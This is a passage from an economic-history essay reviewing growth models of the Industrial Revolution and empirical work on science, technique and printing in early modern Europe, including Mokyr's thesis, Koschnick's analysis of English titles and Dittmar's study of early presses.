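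Hansen and Prescott call the switch inevitable. As long as wages and the cost of capital stay constant, any steady growth in factory productivity must eventually bring the cost below 1. But they assume that factory methods kept improving for generations while nobody ran a factory, which is doubtful because people improve machines largely by building and using them. If factory productivity had not grown at all without use, the factories would never have opened. If it had grown only 3.2 percent per generation, the rate Hansen and Prescott assume for farms, the wait in this example would have been more than 1,100 years instead of about a century.

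*Luddites, the Industrial Revolution, and the Demographic Transition* (O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor, 2012) applies the threshold to invention instead. It separates basic knowledge, which is close to Mokyr's propositional knowledge, from applied knowledge, which is the productivity of firms' techniques. Basic knowledge is free to everyone and grows with people's skills. Applied knowledge grows only when firms pay for research, which they do if they expect to profit before rivals can copy the result. Inventions cost less as basic knowledge grows.

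For example, suppose a better loom would earn its inventor £500. Developing it would cost £2,000 in 1500, and the growth of basic knowledge lowers that cost by half a percent a year. Nobody develops it until 1777, when the cost drops below £500. If the market were twice as large and the loom earned £1,000, developing it would become profitable in 1639. A larger market can therefore have the same effect as more knowledge, so we can't tell which of them grew from the date the better loom first appeared.

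O'Rourke and colleagues also explain why early machines hurt skilled workers. Inventors earn more from a technique that many workers can use, and the model assumes that unskilled labour was plentiful when industrialization began. In the model, the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay is

(L / H)^(1/σ) × (A_h / A_l)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here L is unskilled labour, H is skilled labour, A_l and A_h are the productivities of the techniques each group uses, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. If σ is 2 and the productivity of unskilled techniques doubles, skilled workers' relative pay falls by 29 percent. In March 1811, framework knitters near Nottingham broke some sixty stocking frames. O'Rourke and colleagues cite a study of more than 20,000 occupational records, in which one English worker in five was unskilled before 1700 and almost half by 1850. These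 figures fit the deskilling, but they also suggest that unskilled labour was scarcer at the start than in the model.

Assuming a single knowledge threshold for all invention makes the start of growth look more sudden than it may have been. If dyeing required less basic knowledge than steam power, for example, research would have become profitable earlier in dyeing, and economic growth would have sped up gradually.

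### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which technology and population drive each other. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone else can use it, then productivity grows in proportion to the number of people. In a Malthusian economy, higher productivity in turn raises the population. Combining these two statements gives

growth rate of population = k × population

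where k is a constant. Suppose a population starts out growing by 0.1 percent a year. It doubles after 500 years and is then growing by 0.2 percent, so the next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125. After 875 years there are eight times as many people, and their number is growing by 0.8 percent a year. Nothing about the process has changed, but someone who lived through the first five centuries would hardly have noticed any growth.

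The equation can't hold forever, since it makes the population infinite in year 1,000. According to Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), Kremer therefore assumed that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls as income rises in rich ones. In 2001 Charles Jones built another growth model in which progress depends on the number of people producing ideas.

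Galor and Weil try to explain why population growth eventually fell, instead of assuming that it did. In their model, the speed of technical progress depends on the size and education of the population. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents as long as techniques hardly change. Faster change makes schooling more valuable, because what the parents know goes out of date and schooling helps people deal with unfamiliar methods.

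Parents divide their time between earning and raising children, and they care about their children's total earnings. They choose schooling if it raises a child's earnings by a larger percentage than it raises the time spent on that child. Suppose raising a child takes 15 percent of a parent's working time, and a first year of school adds 1.5 percentage points, an increase of 10 percent. No parent will choose school if slow technical change means that the year raises earnings by only 4 percent, but every parent will if faster change raises the gain to 12 percent. A parent who gives 30 percent of her time to children then has time for about 1.8 of them instead of 2.

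This choice produces the late switch. For centuries, a slowly growing population speeds up technical progress a little, but parents don't school their children because progress is too slow to make it worthwhile. When progress passes the critical speed, parents begin to educate their children. Educated children improve techniques faster, which makes schooling even more valuable, and the equilibrium without schooling disappears.

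Population growth speeds up before it slows down. A parent who needs 80 percent of her time to earn a bare living has 20 percent left for children. If her earning power rises by 10 percent, she needs 73 percent, and the time left for children rises by more than a third. Early progress therefore leads to larger families. Once parents are comfortably above subsistence, they stop increasing the time they give to children, so more schooling for each child means fewer children.

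The order of events fits British history fairly well, since income and population rose together in the eighteenth century and fertility in England and Wales peaked only in 1871. But most of the increase in schooling came after British growth had sped up. Galor and Weil report that people born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of school, compared with 5.2 years for those born in the mid-1850s and about 9 for those born around 1900. Schooling seems to us a better explanation of why growth continued than of why it began.

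The deskilling that O'Rourke and colleagues describe is another difficulty. Galor and Weil anticipate it by tying the value of schooling to the arrival of new techniques rather than to the skill needed to use them afterwards. A spinning mill could then raise the return to education while it was new, even if children ended up running its machines. This makes the model consistent with unskilled factory work, but it doesn't make schooling rise any earlier. Mokyr objects more generally that nobody has closely examined the link Galor and Weil draw between technical progress and population. He points out that the fall in birth rates came after the Industrial Revolution and was related to technology in complex ways.

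Galor and Weil also mention a variant in which schooling becomes more valuable as the level of technology rises, however fast technology is changing. In that version, even an economy with a constant population would eventually take off. They prefer their own model because the variant implies that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history.

### New goods from old ones

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, leave out schooling, research and factories. They assume that people tinker with the goods they already have. A tinkerer may modify one good, as Americans did with the axe, or combine several, as when someone put an engine on a glider and got an aeroplane. If M is the number of different goods, the number added in each step is

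P × [α₁ × M + α₂ × (pairs) + α₃ × (triples) + α₄ × (sets of four)]

The chance that a given combination of i goods works is P times αᵢ. This chance is tiny, stays the same over time, and is smaller for larger combinations. Koppl and colleagues set P at about 0.0006 and αᵢ at 1/(6i)², so α₁ is 1/36 and α₄ is 1/576.

With 50 goods there are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. Multiplying each number by its α and adding the products gives 470. Multiplying 470 by 0.0006 gives 0.28, so the economy gains about one new good every three or four steps. The next table repeats this calculation.

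| Step | Number of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 53 |
| 20 | 57 |
| 30 | 63 |
| 40 | 72 |
| 50 | 89 |
| 60 | 157 |
| 62 | 232 |
| 63 | 358 |
| 64 | about 1,100 |
| 65 | more than 50,000 |

The number of goods rises by only a quarter in the first thirty steps. But doubling the number of goods gives roughly sixteen times as many possible sets of four, so the number of new goods added at each step grows much faster than the total. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the takeoff needs no special cause, and that its location in England was "largely accidental".

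They know of only one earlier model, by Jones, that produces the sudden late rise in population, output and income together, and they think it relies on a large number of parameters. Their own test against world output is less demanding than it looks. Output in their model depends on the number of goods, the capital stock and the number of workers, and they use estimates of actual world population for the number of workers. Population also rose sharply after 1800, so part of the bend in their output curve comes directly from the input data.

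The equation also contains nothing to slow growth. By step 65 the number of goods is rising about fiftyfold in a single step, whereas income per head in the leading economies has grown by a fairly steady 1.5 percent or so a year. Koppl and colleagues recall a 1960 article that projected an infinite world population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Koppl and colleagues accept that technology might go through a similar slowdown, but they make no prediction.

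Rulers and thieves can discourage invention in this model by lowering P. Koppl and colleagues retell a Roman story in which the emperor had the inventor of unbreakable glass killed, for fear that it would make gold worthless. They argue that such "grabbing" delays the takeoff but can't prevent it, because even a very low P eventually produces one. This is correct, but halving P roughly doubles the wait. If an economy with secure property takes off after 2,000 years, one where grabbing halves P takes about 4,000. Institutions could therefore determine which country grew rich in any period that historians study, even if every country would eventually do so.

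### Where the dates come from

None of these models predicts that growth would speed up around 1800. Hansen and Prescott chose the starting date and conditions so that the economy begins with farms alone, and set the growth of factory productivity to match incomes after the Second World War. Koppl and colleagues chose their values to fit world output from AD 1 to 2015. With the values used above, the explosion comes at step 65, so each step would have to last about 31 years to put it in the present. One-year steps would put it around AD 65. Galor and Weil derive a sequence of stages without dates.

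The models show that a sharp late acceleration is possible without an outside trigger, but they can't rule one out, because a shock can produce exactly the same curve. In the factory example, if A_factory had stayed at 1 for two generations and then jumped to 3.5 because someone found a cheap way to use coal, wages, population and rents would have been the same in every generation as they were with steady progress. This is because factory productivity affects nothing until factories open. Distinguishing steady progress from a sudden jump therefore requires more than income data. It takes evidence about the idle technology, such as the results of early trials or the estimated running costs of machines that nobody yet found worth building.

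### Why China was not first

China had many times England's population, so if more people meant more ideas, China should have taken off sooner. Galor and Weil describe Chinese farming as sophisticated, with high yields per acre, and Hansen and Prescott think China may have had a larger stock of usable knowledge than England.

Hansen and Prescott reply that institutions and policies may have made the difference, because a government that obstructs new methods keeps factory productivity low and delays the switch, possibly forever. This is plausible, but it undercuts much of their claim that the transition was inevitable, which they could derive only by leaving such obstacles out of the model.

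Galor and Weil say that differences in culture or public schooling would affect when a country escapes stagnation. They also suggest that Europe benefited from land in the Americas. Imported grain and emigration eased the pressure on European land in the nineteenth century, when incomes had begun to rise but birth rates had not yet fallen. This relief might help explain why Europe pulled so far ahead, but it came too late to explain why growth started there.

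One could also apply these models to the whole world, or at least to all the regions that exchanged ideas. A large Chinese population would then have contributed to inventions that British firms later used. Historians could use the models to estimate when growth should begin somewhere, but would need another theory to explain where. In Koppl and colleagues' equation, the number of people has no effect on invention, so China's size would not make growth start earlier there. It is hard to see why population has no effect, since more tinkerers should be able to try more combinations.

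### Tests on English data

Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, found no evidence of feedback from population to technology in records from pre-industrial England. This counts against Kremer's model and Galor and Weil's, though not decisively. The test relied on day wages, which had no trend until the end of the eighteenth century, whereas annual earnings rose by 0.45 percent a year from 1660. And if English inventors used ideas from France and Italy, the size of the English population was the wrong thing to measure.

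Other English evidence supports the same conclusion. England had about as many people in the 1630s as in 1300, yet productivity began to grow only around 1600, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. A model based on English population alone would predict the same pace of progress at both dates. The model could fit the evidence if printing changed the constant k by allowing each idea to reach more people, but the explanation would then rest partly on the printing press.

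The two-technology model does better. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated how fast England's population could grow without lowering real earnings. The limit was 0.4 percent a year from 1570 to 1760 and 1.5 percent from 1761 to 1850. Tepper and Borowiecki (2015) also found a very large rise in this limit between the late seventeenth century and the early nineteenth.

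Crafts and Mills calculate the limit by dividing the yearly growth in the demand for labour by β, the percentage by which earnings fall when the population grows by 1 percent.

| Period | Growth in labour demand (% a year) | β | Limit (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1570–1760 | 1.28 | 3.18 | 0.4 |
| 1761–1850 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 1.5 |

Faster growth in the demand for labour alone would have raised the limit to about 0.5 percent. The fall in β alone would have raised it to almost 1.2 percent. By these figures, most of the improvement came from extra people lowering earnings less than before, as Hansen and Prescott's model predicts for an economy that is moving production off the land.

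Regional figures fit too. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 percent and real wages by 23 percent. In rural Dorset, the population rose by only 80 percent and real wages fell by 25 percent. Crafts and Mills call these wage comparisons rough because they had to use national prices and farm labourers' pay. In Hansen and Prescott's model, workers would have moved until wages were equal everywhere, so the actual economy must have adjusted much more slowly than the model assumes.

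The estimates of β are too uncertain to settle the matter. Crafts and Mills say none of theirs is precise. Bouscasse and colleagues' comparable figure is 0.70. Møller and Sharp (2008), in *Malthus in Cointegration Space*, found that population had a negligible effect on real income between 1560 and 1760. Estimates for roughly the same economy range from about zero to more than three. Crafts and Mills chose 1760 as the dividing year and got similar limits with 1750 and 1770, but comparing two long periods can't show whether the economy crossed a threshold or received a shock.

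Simulations by Crafts and Mills suggest that the timing involved some luck. Late in the eighteenth century, people began to marry younger and fewer died of diseases such as smallpox. Crafts and Mills treat most of this as unrelated to income, and estimate that without it real earnings would have grown by 1.15 percent a year from 1780 to 1840, instead of 0.15 percent. If the same population surge had hit an economy still bound by the old limit, earnings would have fallen to 12 percent of their 1780 level by 1840. They don't regard this figure as realistic, since people would have reacted long before then. They also leave out any effect of population on invention. Still, a surge a few decades earlier might have done serious damage, and we can't tell from a model in which the switch must come eventually whether England would still have reached it when it did.

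### Stored knowledge and working knowledge

The models disagree about what effect knowledge had before 1800, although none of them treats it as wasted. In O'Rourke and colleagues' model, a better understanding of air pressure in 1650 did not raise output at the time, but it made an engine cheaper to invent later. In Hansen and Prescott's model, farming methods fed more people immediately, while factory methods went unused. In Kremer's model and Galor and Weil's, knowledge was in use all along and led to a larger population. In Koppl and colleagues' model, each new good was useful immediately and was also an ingredient for later ones.

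Knowledge in use should raise productivity, even if population growth keeps wages flat. Bouscasse and colleagues found no such rise in England before 1600, with a margin of error of about 1 percent a decade either way. Hansen and Prescott assume that farm productivity grew by 0.9 percent a decade, which is only just within that margin. Galor and Weil cite an estimate that world population grew by 0.064 percent a year from AD 1 to 1750. If wages responded to population as they did in England, productivity growth of less than half a percent a decade would have been enough to support that population growth, and the English data can't distinguish such slow progress from none.

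The lack of a detectable rise in productivity during a century and a half of printing is easier to explain if much of the new knowledge was not yet being used in production. But this assumption is also convenient, because unused knowledge doesn't affect output, so output data can't disprove it. The explanation also requires that inventors after 1750 drew on what earlier philosophers and craftsmen had learned, and only evidence about how those inventors worked can show whether they did.

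## When theory and craft began to improve each other

Mokyr believes that growth lasted because inventors after 1750 drew on earlier science and craft. Europe had seen clusters of important inventions before, such as those of the fifteenth century, but each petered out. The cluster that began in the 1760s continued past 1820 as inventors improved the first machines, for example with the self-acting spinning mule in 1825 and the hot-blast iron furnace in 1829. Mokyr can easily imagine that Europe might instead have adopted spinning machines, wrought iron and stationary steam engines, and stopped there.

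### Why techniques stop improving

The knowledge of nature behind a technique, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base, can be very small. In the eighteenth century James Lind recommended citrus fruit against scurvy without knowing that the disease comes from a lack of vitamin C. A captain who ran out of lemons could find out whether vinegar or boiled lemon juice would work as well only by trying them on his crew.

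According to Mokyr, a wider base of knowledge helps inventors avoid projects that cannot work and see which features of a technique to adjust. Newton worked on alchemy, but nineteenth-century chemists knew enough not to try turning other metals into gold. If the base stays the same, tinkering brings smaller and smaller gains, much as adding labourers to a fixed area of land does.

Techniques can in turn add to the knowledge they rest on, by giving scientists new facts, instruments and puzzles. Oddities in fermentation, for example, led Louis Pasteur towards the germ theory of disease. Mokyr calls the feedback between propositional and prescriptive knowledge positive when growth in one raises the returns from work on the other. He thinks this feedback was absent or negative for most of history and became positive in the eighteenth century.

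Positive feedback between science and technique does not guarantee that growth will sustain itself. Suppose an advance in science worth 100 leads to better techniques worth 50, and these lead to new science worth 25. If each step continues to be worth half the one before, the total approaches 200 and progress stops. The process keeps going only if each advance leads to another at least as large. Mokyr's thesis therefore requires feedback that is strong as well as positive.

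### From air pressure to the steam engine

In the 1640s the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli worked out why suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten metres. He filled a glass tube, closed at one end, with mercury and stood it upside down in a dish of mercury. The column dropped to a height of about 76 centimetres and stayed there. Torricelli concluded that air has weight, and that its pressure on the mercury in the dish held the column up. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same pressure can support about 10.3 metres of water. In 1648 Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a similar tube up a mountain in central France, and the column was shorter at the top, where there was less air above it.

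Over the next two decades Otto von Guericke in Germany and Robert Boyle in England pumped the air out of vessels and showed how hard the atmosphere presses on them. The pressure is about ten tonnes per square metre. If there is a vacuum beneath a piston half a metre across, the air above pushes it down with a force of about two tonnes.

Atmospheric pressure could drive a mine pump if someone could make a vacuum cheaply and repeatedly. In 1690 Denis Papin, a French physicist who had worked with Boyle, described a small cylinder in which he boiled a little water under a piston. When the steam cooled, it condensed and left a near-vacuum, and the air pushed the piston down. Newcomen's engine of 1712 applied the same principle on a much larger scale. A spray of cold water condensed the steam, the piston came down, and a rocking beam lifted the pump rods at its other end.

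Historians have no firm evidence that Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read Papin, so one link between the science and his engine is uncertain. He also didn't strictly need the right theory, since someone who believed that nature abhors a vacuum would also have expected the piston to move. But that older belief gave no way to calculate the force, whereas the theory of air pressure can be used to work out how wide a cylinder must be to drain a mine of a given depth.

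Technology later influenced science in turn. Nuvolari's *Innovation as economic history* (2026), a reappraisal of Mokyr's work, notes that sceptics cite steam as their example of technology leading science. Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, after engineers had argued over whether high-pressure engines were better than low-pressure ones. Newcomen's engine came about 70 years after Torricelli's tube, and Carnot's work came more than a century after the engine. If every exchange between science and technology had been that slow, such exchanges could hardly have sustained fast growth.

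James Watt, who greatly improved Newcomen's engine, had no doubt about his debt to science. In a letter that Nuvolari quotes, he wrote that he and his partner Matthew Boulton owed much of their success "to the accurate philosophy of the last age". He also credited the enterprise and wealth of his own time, and the decline of prejudice.

### Wrong theory and better waterwheels

The waterwheel is a better case for feedback, because theorists and engineers worked on it at the same time. In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent calculated how much power an undershot wheel, which turns when a stream strikes its blades, could take from the water. If the water moves at speed V and the blades at speed u, he took the force to be proportional to (V − u)². Power is force times speed, so it is proportional to

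u × (V − u)²

The wheel's power is greatest when its blades move at a third of the water's speed. The wheel then captures 4/27, or about 15 percent, of the stream's power.

Parent mistakenly treated the wheel as a single blade moving away from the water. On a real wheel, water that misses one blade strikes the next. The force is therefore proportional to V − u, the difference between the speeds of the water and the blades. The wheel works best when its blades move at half the speed of the water, and it can capture at most 50 percent of the water's energy. Jean-Charles de Borda published this correction in 1767.

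The English engineer John Smeaton had by then investigated the question with a model wheel. He measured how much water he used, how far it fell, and how much weight the wheel could raise. In 1759 he reported that undershot wheels delivered up to about a third of the water's power, roughly twice Parent's limit. Overshot wheels, which water fills from above, delivered about two thirds.

Koschnick takes the wider history from the historian Terry Reynolds, who found that the theorists' first predictions were usually wrong but that their disagreements gave engineers specific questions to test. Engineers had previously changed a water wheel and seen whether it worked better. They now used working models, varied one thing at a time and measured the results, and these results improved the theory of moving water.

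Traditional wheels had an efficiency of about 30 to 40 percent, and the improved ones reached 60 to 80 percent. Raising efficiency from 35 to 70 percent lets a mill grind twice as much grain with the same stream. Smeaton deserves only part of the credit, because the higher range also includes the curved-blade undershot wheel that Jean-Victor Poncelet designed in the 1820s using Borda's theory. Overshot wheels were also ancient, so a miller with a high enough fall of water could have had much of the gain without any new science.

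According to Nuvolari, Smeaton rather than Watt is the model figure in Mokyr's account. Smeaton is an awkward choice because Mokyr argues that techniques stall unless people understand why they work, while Smeaton mainly wanted to know which design worked best. Mokyr can reply that a table of measured results is itself knowledge of nature. That is a fair use of his definition, but it means that inventors often gained a way of testing things from science rather than a theory.

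### Measuring innovation and borrowing from titles

A few well-documented cases can't show how common such exchanges were, so Koschnick tested Mokyr's thesis on the English titles and patents he had used to count works of science and technique. He classed physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias as science, and technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents as technique.

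Few early works cite their sources, so he had to infer both innovation and borrowing from the wording of titles. He adapted a language model trained mostly on early English texts, because a model trained on modern English might not link "fire engine" to its old meaning, a steam engine. The model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, and titles with similar meanings get similar lists.

A title counts as innovative if later titles in its field resemble it more than earlier ones do:

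innovation = similarity to the next 20 years of its field / similarity to all earlier titles in its field

In each case he averages over only the 20 most similar titles. If a book on pumps has an average similarity of 0.66 to later technical titles and 0.60 to earlier ones, its score is 1.1.

Borrowing compares a title with its closest predecessors:

borrowing from science = the title's similarity to recent science / its predecessors' similarity to recent science

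"Recent" means the previous 20 years, and the predecessors are the 20 technical titles from those years that most resemble the new one. If the book on pumps has a similarity of 0.50 to recent science, and its predecessors averaged 0.40, its score is 1.25. He uses the same method to measure how much scientific authors borrowed from technique.

Koschnick then compared titles from the same field and year to see whether those with more borrowing were also more innovative. His main samples contain 3,119 technical and 2,940 scientific titles. The samples end in 1779 because the innovation score requires 20 years of later titles.

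### What he found

The table shows how much more innovative a title was if its borrowing score was twice as high. The percentages for 1740–1759 follow from Koschnick's coefficients.

| Period | Technical works borrowing from science | Scientific works borrowing from technique | Patents borrowing from science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | Less innovative | No clear difference | Not measured |
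| 1720–1739 | Turning from negative to positive | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 1740–1759 | 8.8% | 9.5% | No clear difference |
| 1760–1779 | 10.6% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

This is close to the timing Mokyr proposed. Before 1720, technical writers who drew on science were less innovative than others in their field. Koschnick found that many of them relied on traditional knowledge from medicine or farming, and others promoted uneconomic schemes, such as melting metal with a burning glass. By 1740 such writers were drawing on a wider range of subjects, including electricity and chemistry.

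Real authors' borrowing scores differ by much less than a doubling, so the effect in practice is smaller. In the mid-eighteenth century, technical works by Fellows of the Royal Society scored only 8.7 percent higher on borrowing from science than comparable works. At the 1760–1779 rate, that difference is associated with about 1.2 percent more innovation.

For patents, the relationship became positive only in 1760–1779, and it was nearly as strong for borrowing from applied physics alone (9.1 percent). It was strongest in engines, food, glass, metals, mining, pottery and shipping. Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles. The patent sample has only 784 entries, so the results for single industries are less secure than the overall result.

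He also tested whether particular methods made borrowing more productive. Technical authors gained more from science when their titles were close in meaning to terms for precise measurement, such as calibration, which fits Smeaton's work on waterwheels. For scientific works, precise measurement, Newtonian mechanics and the scientific method each seemed to help when he tested it alone, but he could not clearly separate their effects.

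### Could fashion explain the result?

If English writing in general had changed around 1740, unrelated books might have begun to sound more alike, and this could have been measured as an exchange of ideas. Koschnick therefore repeated the test with 14 subjects that should not have helped inventors or scientists, including poetry, drama and travel writing, and found no increase over time. He then repeated it with every other subject in the catalogue. In 1760–1779, none of the 45 comparisons gave an effect as large as borrowing between science and technique. If all 46 effects were equally likely to be the largest, the chance of this would be 1 in 46, or about 2 percent. In 1740–1759, only scientific authors' borrowing from medicine, a field that others might well count as science, gave a larger effect.

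He also had a modern language model rewrite all the titles in a simpler style. This changed more than half the words, but the positive results after 1740 remained. When he shuffled titles randomly between years, the effect vanished, as it should. However, one result for 1760–1779 was no longer statistically significant when he included patents in the material for measuring borrowing.

These checks make a general change in style an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a fashion for science in particular. Suppose dyers found from 1740 that titles mentioning chemistry sold better. The first such title would score high on both borrowing and innovation, because others copied its wording, even if nobody's dyes improved. Rewriting the titles would not remove this effect, since the chemistry is part of their content.

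The innovation score also doesn't measure whether an idea was right. One of the 20 highest-scoring physics titles is Alexander Ross's attack on the natural philosophy of Sir Kenelm Digby. Koschnick thinks it scored well because of Digby's influence rather than Ross's.

Koschnick compared his innovation scores with other evidence, but the agreement is weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the scores have a correlation of 0.02 with later references to a patent for 1720–1799, and 0.07 with the number of editions of a book. Even citations and market value, two standard modern measures of a patent's importance, have a correlation of only 0.11. The best reply to the worry about fashion is that he got similar results for the years after 1760 when he replaced the patent scores with these later references, which don't depend on similar wording.

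Koschnick himself stresses that he found an association between titles. Abler authors may have both read more widely and had better ideas. Comparing titles within the same field and year rules out some other explanations, such as a naval war that raised demand for both navigation manuals and astronomical tables, but it doesn't rule out differences between authors.

Inferring national growth from titles is a much larger step. Koschnick treats the patent result as evidence of higher productivity in the real economy, and the whole study as strong support for the view that ideas drove the Industrial Revolution. But his data contain no output, wages or costs, and a patent can influence later patents without making anything cheaper. He estimates whether the feedback was positive, but not whether it was strong enough to sustain growth. His sample also ends in 1779, so it can't show why invention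 did not fade after 1800, which is what Mokyr most wants to explain.

The dates also limit how much the feedback could explain. Bouscasse and colleagues found that English productivity began to rise around 1600, when borrowing from science was still associated with less innovation in technique. The feedback became positive only around 1740, so it may have helped growth speed up but could not have started it.

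### Did science cause the Industrial Revolution?

For a long time, most historians thought that science contributed very little to industry. Nuvolari traces this consensus to the historian Rupert Hall, who argued in 1974 that science began to matter much for industry only in the second half of the nineteenth century. The sceptics' best evidence is the machines that transformed the cotton industry. The historian of technology Donald Cardwell wrote that these machines contained nothing "that would have puzzled Archimedes".

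The main dissenters were A. E. Musson and Eric Robinson. In 1969 they described several inventions, especially in chemistry, that did owe something to science. They argued that science also helped indirectly by spreading the use of experiment and precise measurement. Most historians regarded these inventions as exceptions.

The historian Margaret Jacob has also argued that Newtonian science was important to British industry. *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* (Ó Gráda 2014) reviews her book on the subject. Koschnick counts Ó Gráda among those who think science was too undeveloped to have had a direct effect. But Ó Gráda also stresses the precise measurement that industry adopted from the makers of scientific instruments, so he is not claiming that science was irrelevant.

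Mokyr agrees with the sceptics that few important inventions came directly from scientific discoveries, and thinks science became decisive for production only after 1870. Before then, he thinks, the important influences were the scientific method, the habit of sharing results openly, and the belief that knowledge should improve material life. This makes his thesis more plausible but also harder to test, because if useful knowledge includes craft experience and measured regularities as well as science, almost any invention can count as an example of it.

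In chemistry, hopes ran far ahead of results. The Scottish physician William Cullen taught that chemical theory would guide farmers, druggists and metalworkers, and people from the chemical trades came to hear his lectures. Mokyr reports that this "marriage" of philosophy and practice "remained barren for many decades". As late as 1790, the best chemists could do little to help manufacturers understand why colours faded or why some fabrics took dye better than others. Koschnick, citing Musson and Robinson, says that dyers relied increasingly on chemical theory by the end of the century. Both may be right, since dyers could have relied on theory that didn't work. In that case, some of the borrowing from chemistry in Koschnick's data may have done little for production.

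Textiles are the most serious problem for the thesis. Koschnick finds no significant benefit from science in this industry, which by Clark's figures accounts for well over half of England's productivity growth between the 1760s and the 1860s. He suggests that textile inventors advanced mainly by tinkering, as the sceptics have always said.

There are two reasonable replies. The chemist Claude Berthollet invented chlorine bleaching, an important gain for textiles, in the 1780s, too late for Koschnick's sample. Mokyr could also accept that tinkerers invented the first spinning machines, because he claims only that tinkering alone would have stopped producing improvements. His account then depends on whether science contributed to the improvements of the following decades, which evidence from before 1780 can't settle.

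Science matters less in Robert Allen's explanation. As Nuvolari summarizes it, British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel were profitable in Britain before they were elsewhere. Mokyr objects that industry often began in English counties where wages were low but skilled mechanics were plentiful. Nuvolari thinks the two accounts may be compatible, since an inventor needs both the ability to build a machine and a reason to build it. He adds that Mokyr never considers whether growing demand from overseas trade and empire could have set off the Industrial Revolution.

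In a 2012 review, Clark complained that Mokyr's method, with so much detail and so many causes, was a return to a casual kind of history. Nuvolari replies that Mokyr's narratives produce hypotheses that others can test. Koschnick's study supports this reply because it tested whether borrowing from science made a difference after 1740, and could have found that it did not.

Nuvolari's main reservation is that the thesis explains why industrialization came in the eighteenth century and in western Europe better than it explains why Britain was first. France and the Netherlands also had people who wanted to apply science to the trades. Mokyr answers that the British were more practical and better at the small improvements that make an invention profitable. If French authors also began to gain from borrowing around 1740, the feedback between theory and craft can't explain Britain's lead. Koschnick's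 method would be hard to apply in France because it relies on long, descriptive title pages, an English custom that French and German printers did not adopt.

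## How printed and written knowledge reached people who could use it

Natural philosophers and craftsmen can learn from each other only if each can get hold of what the other knows. Mokyr uses the term "access cost" for the money, time and effort a person needs to find, obtain and understand knowledge that someone else has. A correct theory of waterwheels in a Latin folio is no use to a millwright who has never heard of the book, can't afford it or can't read it.

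### Finding, obtaining and understanding

Readers outside the printing towns of sixteenth-century Germany often did not know which books existed. According to a historian whom Dittmar quotes, they depended on travelling traders and word of mouth. A reader who did hear of a book then had to pay for transport on top of its price. Carriage and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, or nearly a day and a half of wages per book. Language was another barrier, since 72 percent of the books printed in Europe between 1450 and 1500 were in Latin.

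Lowering one of these barriers may help one reader a great deal and another hardly at all. Suppose a millwright needs two days to find out that a treatise exists, ten days' wages to buy it, and 200 days to learn enough Latin to follow it. Cutting the price by two thirds reduces his total of 212 days of work by only about 3 percent. A physician who already reads Latin needs only 12 days, and the same price cut reduces that by more than half. Cheap printing therefore helped people who were already educated the most, while a millwright gained much more from a translation.

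### What early presses did for cities

Dittmar tested whether printing helped the cities that had it. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 European cities he lists. His main result is that these cities grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, but his separate estimates vary widely. When he adjusts for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions, an early press is associated with a population about 21 percent larger by 1600. The same cities had not grown significantly faster in the previous century.

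Printers may still have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, as Jara-Figueroa and colleagues did in their study of famous births. Distance mattered because printers kept secret the precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast type, and nobody published a full description until 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had learned the trade in Mainz or from someone trained there.

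In Dittmar's data, a city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and grew about 3 percent less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, that 3 percent average difference came from having 6 fewer presses per 100 cities, so each press raised its own city's growth by about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. His exact estimate is 0.58, which means a press made a city's population 78 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. The standard error is so large that the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 200 percent.

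Dittmar checked whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster in 1400–1500 and found no statistically significant difference. However, his estimate of the link between distance and growth is larger for that century than for 1500–1600, and it falls short of significance only because it is less precise. In an earlier version of his article, he compared cities within the same country and found the opposite sign for 1400–1500. The check is therefore inconclusive, and the 21 percent estimate is a safer guide than the 78 percent one.

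Ports account for most of the effect of early presses on city growth. Among cities with complete population records, the ratio of 1600 to 1500 population was about four times as high in ports with an early press as in ports without one. The size of this difference is doubtful because it comes from only 45 ports, 16 of which had presses. Inland cities with presses had no clear advantage.

The difference between ports and inland cities fits what printers were selling to merchants. The first known printed mathematics text, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade, and a printed account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. By 1550 printers had issued hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic, accounts and business practice. Dittmar thinks print did less to spread industrial techniques, which still spread mainly when skilled workers moved. If he is right,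 the first large fall in access costs helped merchants much more than the people who made goods.

Such gains would not appear in national averages. More people died than were born in early modern cities, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Suppose a tenth of the population lived in towns, and 58 percent of those townspeople lived in places with presses, the share in Dittmar's sample in 1500. If printing made those places a fifth larger, it moved just over 1 percent of the population into them. If each migrant then produced 50 percent more than on the farm, national income per head rose by little more than half a percent over a century. No series of early incomes is accurate enough to show a rise that small.

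### Letters between scholars and practical men

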